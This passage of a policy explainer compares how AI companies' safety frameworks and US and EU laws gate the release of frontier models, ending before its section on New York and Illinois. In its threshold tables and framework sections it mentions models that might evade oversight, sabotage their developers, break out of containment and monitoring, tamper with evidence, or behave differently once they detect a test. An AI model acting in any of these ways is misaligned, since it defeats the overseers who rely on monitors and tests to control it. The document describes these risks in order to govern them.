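# Deployment gates: what developers must show before they may use a capability

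## What is a deployment gate, and what are its parts?

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids a use of a product or system until the developer has shown that it meets a stated requirement. Medicines, medical devices and banks have had such gates for decades. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who add air travel and power generation to the industries where such permission is common. Since 2023, gates have also spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The company that builds such a model usually writes the rule too. A typical rule bars the company from releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until the company can reliably stop users from getting that help.

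The requirement is what must be true or in place before the use may begin. In AI it is often a safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk of a capability, such as a classifier that screens requests for misuse. The threshold is the level of capability, risk or size at which the requirement starts to apply. Many gates come in a series, and each one opens a new stage, or permitted scope of use. A looser stage allows more users or more uses, or has fewer restrictions.

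### Disclosure and liability

A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish or report something, but the developer may go ahead with the use whatever the report contains. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) contrast this with US drug regulation, and use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The US government's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain AI models to report test results to the government, but no approval depended on the results.

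The difference affects the testing. A drug company needs the regulator's consent, so the regulator can dictate how the company runs its trials. The regulator also tends to require stronger evidence than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. A developer that only has to report can satisfy the duty with a minimal test, unless the law specifies a better one.

Some laws bind companies to rules they write themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.) If the framework includes a gate, the company must follow it, but the company decides what the gate requires.

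Liability leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because the regulator lacks perfect information and the firm gives less weight to a penalty that it may never face or could not pay in full.

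These criteria conflict for frontier AI. The developer knows its model far better than any official does, which favours liability, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, which favours a gate. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the two. The developer would submit a safety case before acting, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within set limits. The developer would be liable if claims in the safety case later proved false.

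### The seven parts

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early public argument for gates in AI, lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Comparing AI with devices and banks takes a finer division. "Accountability", for instance, covers both judging the evidence and rewriting the rule, and those powers often sit with different bodies. A gate has seven parts:

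1. The use covered is the activity that the rule forbids for the time being. It may be sale or public release. In METR's 2023 example of a model that could help make bioweapons, it extends to use by the developer's own staff.
2. The threshold separates the products that must pass the gate from those that need not.
3. The requirement is what must hold before the use begins, for instance that a determined attacker cannot get dangerous help from the model.
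4. The evidence accepted is the kind of proof that counts. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a range of tests for weapons-related skill. At the expensive end, novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. At the cheap end, the model answers questions about biology, and in 2024 most tests were of that sort.
5. The decider is the person or body who judges whether the evidence meets the requirement.
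6. The consequence of failure may be a delay, a narrower use or a halt to further development. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.
7. The power to change the rule matters because whoever holds it can loosen the other six parts. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

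A government can also hold back a use without a gate in this sense. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a voluntary evaluation of frontier models and disclaimed any licensing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) recounts that the government nevertheless went on to use export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the controls so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes AI licensing, objects that nobody knew what would make the models safe enough to release. By this account, the controls had a decider and a consequence, but no stated requirement for a developer to meet.

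### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has trained a model that can break into the software that runs water plants and power stations. The company's rule covers three uses, each less restricted than the last: testing by 60 of its own staff, access for 25 security firms and utilities that it has vetted, and general release to anyone with an account. The company tests the model on 40 staged break-ins against copies of real control systems. It worries about a model that could complete 20 of them unaided, so it sets the threshold at 10 to leave room for error. The new model completes 14, so the rule applies.

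For internal testing, the requirement is that the company logs every session and keeps the model's weights on isolated machines. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. The evidence is an outside security audit, which finds no serious problems. The company's safety committee, which decides at every stage, then lets the 60 staff begin testing.

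The company can admit the 25 customers only if its classifier stops at least 95 per cent of attack requests. The evidence is a trial on 2,000 attack requests written by people who did not build the classifier. The classifier stops 1,930 of them, or 96.5 per cent, so the customers get access.

General release has a stricter requirement, because strangers will try things that vetted customers would not. The committee reads three months of logs from the customers, which only the previous stage could have produced. An outside team also gets 500 hours to try to get a working attack out of the model, and the model passes only if the team fails. The team succeeds at hour 130, so under the rule the model stays with the 25 customers while the company repairs the classifier. A new team then starts the 500 hours again.

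During the delay, a rival releases a similar model, and the sales director proposes cutting the test from 500 hours to 100. A 100-hour test would have found nothing, so if the sales director could amend the rule alone, the unrepaired model would pass. But only the company's board of directors can amend the rule, with 30 days' public notice, and no amendment applies to a model already under review.

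A fourth use, publishing the weights, would be much harder to gate. The Carnegie Endowment notes that anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The classifier would not help either, because it runs on the company's own servers.

### The two errors

A gate can let an unsafe use through or block a safe one. In 2023, METR wanted tests that reliably catch early warnings, but doubted whether anyone could build them without "constantly sounding false alarms".

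Lowering the score at which a gate blocks a model lets fewer unsafe models through but blocks more safe ones. In a made-up example, a test gives danger scores to 200 models, of which 100 are safe to release and 100 are not. Safe models average 35 points and unsafe ones 65. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the two groups overlap. If the gate blocks every model that scores 50 or more, it lets through about 16 unsafe models and blocks about 16 safe ones. If the threshold is 40 instead, only about 5 unsafe models get through, but the gate blocks about 37 safe ones.

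The direction of the trade-off does not depend on these numbers. Let c be the cut-off, U(c) the share of unsafe models that score below c, and S(c) the share of safe models that do. The gate wrongly passes U(c) of the unsafe models and wrongly blocks 1 − S(c) of the safe ones. Lowering c makes the gate stricter and can never raise U(c) or S(c), so the share of unsafe models wrongly passed falls or stays the same, while the share of safe models wrongly blocked rises or stays the same.

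Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. If an improved test halves the scatter, a line at 50 passes only about 2 unsafe models and blocks only about 2 safe ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that current AI tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions need large safety margins, and that better tests would allow smaller ones. The invented company used such a margin when it set its threshold at 10 break-ins, although its real worry was 20. Because of that margin, some harmless models have to go through the whole procedure.

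In practice the evidence has lagged behind the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is weak evidence that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence of safety than it was.

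When it is unclear from the evidence whether a use is safe, the burden of proof largely determines which error occurs. Requiring the developer to show that the use is safe blocks some safe uses, while requiring someone else to show that it is dangerous allows some unsafe ones.

### The if-then commitment

Most AI gates grew out of a conditional promise. As the Carnegie Endowment describes it, if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Capability X is the threshold, and having the mitigations in place is the requirement. The promise to delay makes the commitment a gate, because without it the developer has only promised to work on safeguards.

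The idea took shape in 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several organisations on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic (2023) issued the first company policy, which took effect on 19 September, and METR published its general argument for such policies a week later. In October Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, called on the major companies to lay out "if-then commitments": specific safety measures they would take if specific red-line capabilities turned up in their systems. They meant these commitments to serve until regulation was complete, and wanted outsiders to scrutinise them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

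Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about AI risk could support the same text. It would require safeguards soon if dangerous capabilities arrived soon, and little more than testing if they arrived late or never. The weakness was that a cautious company might stop while a careless competitor carried on. METR's 2023 text therefore suggested an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought the risk from others unacceptable, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The aim was to push companies to build safeguards faster and to try out practices that regulators could later adopt.

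Unlike drug approval, which every new drug needs, an if-then commitment requires extra safeguards only once somebody concludes that an AI model has reached the threshold. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, the model can be deployed without those safeguards. In 2025, several developers reduced this risk by applying stronger safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so this standard, applied strictly, could cover almost every capable model.

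### Five fields compared

The table shows the usual pattern in each field, though individual rules vary. The biggest difference is that device makers and banks have to persuade an outside authority, while AI companies mostly make the decision themselves.

| Part | Company AI frameworks | Frontier AI law | Device approval | Bank licensing | Data requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Release; sometimes internal use or further training | Development and release of the largest models | Sale for a stated medical purpose | Taking deposits | Use of a model for a stated purpose, such as calculating a bank's capital |
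| Threshold | A dangerous capability | Size of the model or developer | Risk of the device | Any firm that wants to do the business | Purpose of the model |
| Requirement | Safeguards that match the capability | Mostly a published framework that the developer follows | Safety and effectiveness, or comparability with a device already on sale | Capital, controls and suitable managers | Enough relevant and reliable data |
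| Evidence accepted | The company's tests, sometimes with outside testers | The framework and the developer's reports | Test data, with clinical trials for many high-risk devices | Business plan, finances and background checks | Data records and validation results |
| Who decides | The company | Mostly the company | The regulator | The supervisor | The supervisor, or the organisation itself |
| Consequence of failure | Delay, narrower release or a halt | Mostly penalties afterwards | No sale | No licence, or a restricted one | A simpler method, or no use |
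| Who may change the rule | The company | The legislature; the company for its own framework | The legislature and the regulator | The legislature and the supervisor | Whoever set the standard |

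## How do AI companies' own safety frameworks decide whether a model is released?

AI companies that decide for themselves whether to release a model usually do so under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards their most capable models need and when. The frameworks of three leading developers have become less alike. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still works much like the if-then commitments of 2023, in that a model that reaches a threshold is not released until safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that structure but lets the company use more judgement at each step. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, relies mostly on regular public reports about risk.

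All three companies define their thresholds by what a model could do, or help someone do. The table shortens their wording.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help | Helps groups with low to medium resources do severe harm; a lower level covers significant harm | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training |
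| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes one without human help | No separate level | Stands in for the few experts who could design one |
| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Gives enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | None |
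| Manipulation | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | None |
| Acting against its developers | Under research, no threshold | Can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control | Has the access and skill to carry out disastrous sabotage |
| Automated AI research | High: equals a mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: automates research fully | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles in pace |

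Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the first danger for which an OpenAI model reached the Critical level. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only some of the thresholds for AI research include a number to compare with a test score. For the rest, someone at the company has to decide whether the results amount to "meaningful" or "significant" help.

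### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI staff will use the agent. A big change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also lead to new tests. Each model first goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and include topics such as fixing failed laboratory work.

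A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score badly on such tests no matter what it knew. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, and gives it the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

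The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. It considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

If the model has reached a High threshold, OpenAI's staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways the harm could occur, match each with a safeguard and give evidence of how well it works. To show that criminals could not misuse the model, OpenAI might argue that the model withstands jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. The evidence could be how much effort hired attackers needed to break through,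 or how quickly OpenAI had fixed earlier jailbreaks. These are examples, and OpenAI does not commit to any particular safeguard. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

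Whether the gate also covers internal deployment depends on the danger. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires protection against theft during development, but safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access. A model at the High level in cyberattack also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might break through the systems OpenAI uses to contain and watch its models. At the High level in AI research, OpenAI requires only security.

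The Critical level applies to development itself, but the framework barely specifies what it requires. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and in 2025 it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and continued the rest.

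Eleven days later, OpenAI described some of the new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Code that a model writes has to run in stronger isolation, and automated monitors watch every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly stronger.

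OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule the danger out, which is the cautious way to apply an if-then commitment. But it was still working out what to require of a Critical model while a probable one was already in training. The invented company in the first section did not let rule changes affect a model under review. OpenAI has no such safeguard against pressure to release, and in this case it had no detailed standard for one to protect.

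The April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the latest published version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a companion document on its legal duties but called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August it promised a revision. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. This would gate the training of every frontier model, whether or not it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the idea.

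### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the point where a model without safeguards could do severe harm. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to either kind of level.

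Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but because the company has this option, an alert does not by itself delay a release.

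An updated model goes through the full assessment again only if it is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for safety. A company may also make a small private release, such as to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

To judge whether a model speeds up AI research, Google DeepMind uses its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it should be among the first to notice if its models were speeding that research up. The weapons tests, by contrast, need a margin for error because an attacker might work much harder than the company's testers to get a model's help with a weapon.

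A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. At a tracked level, a simpler assessment of the remaining risk is enough. Google DeepMind also recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, using a scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. A model can still proceed with less security if the company judges it adequate on other grounds, such as matching what competitors apply to similar models.

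Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", but the company does not identify this body or say who sits on it. Outsiders can learn more about who approved a release from OpenAI's framework, which at least makes the chief executive answerable.

Google DeepMind's rules for internal deployment depend on the danger. Safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases, because the company considers background checks and access limits enough to address misuse by its own staff. For models that could automate research or evade oversight, the gate also covers what the company calls high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build the company's security systems. For further training, the company requires only adequate security.

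### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In 2026, it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current policy is based on an objection to the gates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind still use. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

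For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it recommends for all developers. It promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may use the model without those classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the model's weights. Anthropic expects these safeguards to meet the standard it recommends but doesn't guarantee it. Releasing a model without them would break its policy, so in this area Anthropic still has something like an ordinary deployment gate.

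For new weapons, what Anthropic recommends for developers differs greatly from what it plans to do itself. It recommends requiring any developer whose model could replace the scarce experts to make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's level 4. Its own plan is to extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats. For sabotage by an AI system, it plans to publish reports on the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring.

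The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a separate list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping different data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the same projects. If Anthropic misses a goal, the policy requires it to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report but sets no other penalty.

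Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the danger from its models as a whole. Each report covers the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. These judgements do not rely on a fixed list of tests. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, but the company now writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

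The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any resulting plans to release or develop models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

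Most releases do not have to wait for a Risk Report. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model. If it concludes that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish its analysis and can keep using the model meanwhile. In the first section's terms, this is a duty to disclose. The policy requires Anthropic to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though the Responsible Scaling Officer can still refuse to approve a release, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause if safety called for one.

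### The automated-research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met the last of its four thresholds, which covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, excellent research teams. The threshold is also meant to cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which is easier to measure and could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

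A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

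AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace means squaring the annual growth factor rather than doubling it. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so one year at double the pace has to bring about 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to reach that threshold, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

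Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. The February wording could have referred to either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant the pace. In July it made the threshold harder to reach by adding that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if AI doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

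In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) follows what happened next through Anthropic's public documents. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the figure. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it admitted that this had happened before and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed the doubling in its current models.

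Anthropic's system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. Developers publish a system card at release to report a model's tests and safeguards. In this card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The second way to meet the threshold depends on the pace of progress across many models, so the company can meet it before any one model does.

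A good reason to let expectations count is that a new model's test scores reflect finished research, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it withheld some of its forecasts from the public version of its Risk Report.

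Meeting the threshold did not in itself require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. It brought the company's own plan for this level into play:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers, which Anthropic had already launched by April
- keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models
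- test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme together
- publish the results in Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent expert body

Anthropic writes in the policy that it "will" do these things, but it leaves most of the details to the Roadmap, whose goals are not binding. The duty to get an outside review is firmer, though its scope is unclear. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. In November, Anthropic said that its progress had met the threshold but its newest model had not, so the duty, read literally, might not yet have applied. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications.

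Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should have to argue convincingly that no user, even one backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. It should have to make the same case for its own staff, up to the chief executive. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

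A doubling of the pace would have had different consequences at other companies. OpenAI sets its Critical level for AI research at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, or a research agent better than any human scientist. A company that had only doubled its pace would probably be at OpenAI's High level, which requires only stronger security. If research had already accelerated substantially, Google DeepMind would need a safety case before any outside release or high-risk internal use. An acceleration that it merely expected would not trigger this requirement, though it might set off an alert. Anthropic's threshold can therefore take effect earliest of the three, but it restricts the company's next steps the least.

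### How an outside study graded the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of what companies have promised predates these events. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The paper gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

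Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

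The second column of scores is more informative than the ranking. Companies could improve most in governance, where other industries have long-established methods and at least one AI company already follows many of them. Most companies had no executive clearly responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on this, three others scored 25 and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Even a company that copied all the best practice would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, use the vague terms "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" respectively.

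The low scores should be read with care. Stelling and colleagues judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better AI risk management, and took their criteria from earlier work by one of them. They also scored companies' written policies, whether or not the companies followed them, so a company with good habits but a vague policy would score badly. The scores are still useful as a measure of how much an outsider can predict from the text, and on that measure the results are discouraging. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause.

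At least two of the twelve frameworks have changed since METR listed them, when Anthropic's was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at 3.0. OpenAI's is still the same version. Google DeepMind has added a section on governance, but it does not resolve the study's criticism that outsiders often cannot tell who makes the final decision. Anthropic still has the officer who earned it 75 per cent, and its Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine. However, it no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do, and such promises raise a company's score under the study's criteria, so its score today could be higher or lower than 34.

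## What do laws and government agreements require before a frontier model is released?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to satisfy an official that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois require documents and make large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The European Union goes further. Developers that signed its code of practice have promised to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after its release. The White House has an agreement with six companies but cannot enforce it.

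| Instrument | What the developer must do | Can it stop a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report by the time of release | Only if the company's own framework forbids the release, and then only through the threat of a fine | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same, and file a statement with a state office | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
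| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, and hire an auditor every year from 2028 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Judge the risk acceptable and report to the AI Office | Yes, though nobody has to approve the model beforehand | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | No | None |

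### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The companies' own thresholds measure dangerous capabilities, but these measure size, so the law covers a very large model even if it is harmless and misses a small dangerous one.

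The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify the thresholds, the safeguards or the outcome of the review.

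The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model. A large developer's report summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers, and a system card can serve as the report. This is a duty to disclose, in the first section's terms, because the company may publish the report at the moment of release and no official has to read it first.

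The law requires even less for internal use. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a new model in its own research without publishing a report. The company must still follow whatever its framework says about internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

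Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on severity and is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Act does not provide for an order to stop a release.

### How the law makes a company's own gate binding

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. The invented company from the first section had a rule against general release of a model until an outside team had failed to break its safeguards in 500 hours. If the company released the model after the team succeeded at hour 130, it would now be breaking the law, even though the company, not legislators, chose the 500-hour test.

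The company can still rewrite the test, but it must publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Read literally, the law would let it cut the test to 100 hours on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the amended framework four weeks later. The transparency report might reveal the change sooner, because it has to summarise the steps the company took under its framework. Unlike the invented company's rule, California's law does not require advance notice of a change or protect a review already under way.

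The law also adds more when a company's framework is precise. An Attorney General could easily prove that a company skipped a 500-hour test, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The law also doesn't enforce the stricter standards that Anthropic only recommends for the industry.

The law makes it risky to publish a strict rule and then ignore it. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

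Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should also forbid releases that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, so that the public has some recourse when a company's own rules are too weak. The group also objects that SB 53 has no built-in way to stay up to date. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

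The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), argues that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use. The report treats it as a first step. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a way to learn about AI risks, but in the meantime the companies' own rules remain the only gates.

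### New York and Illinois

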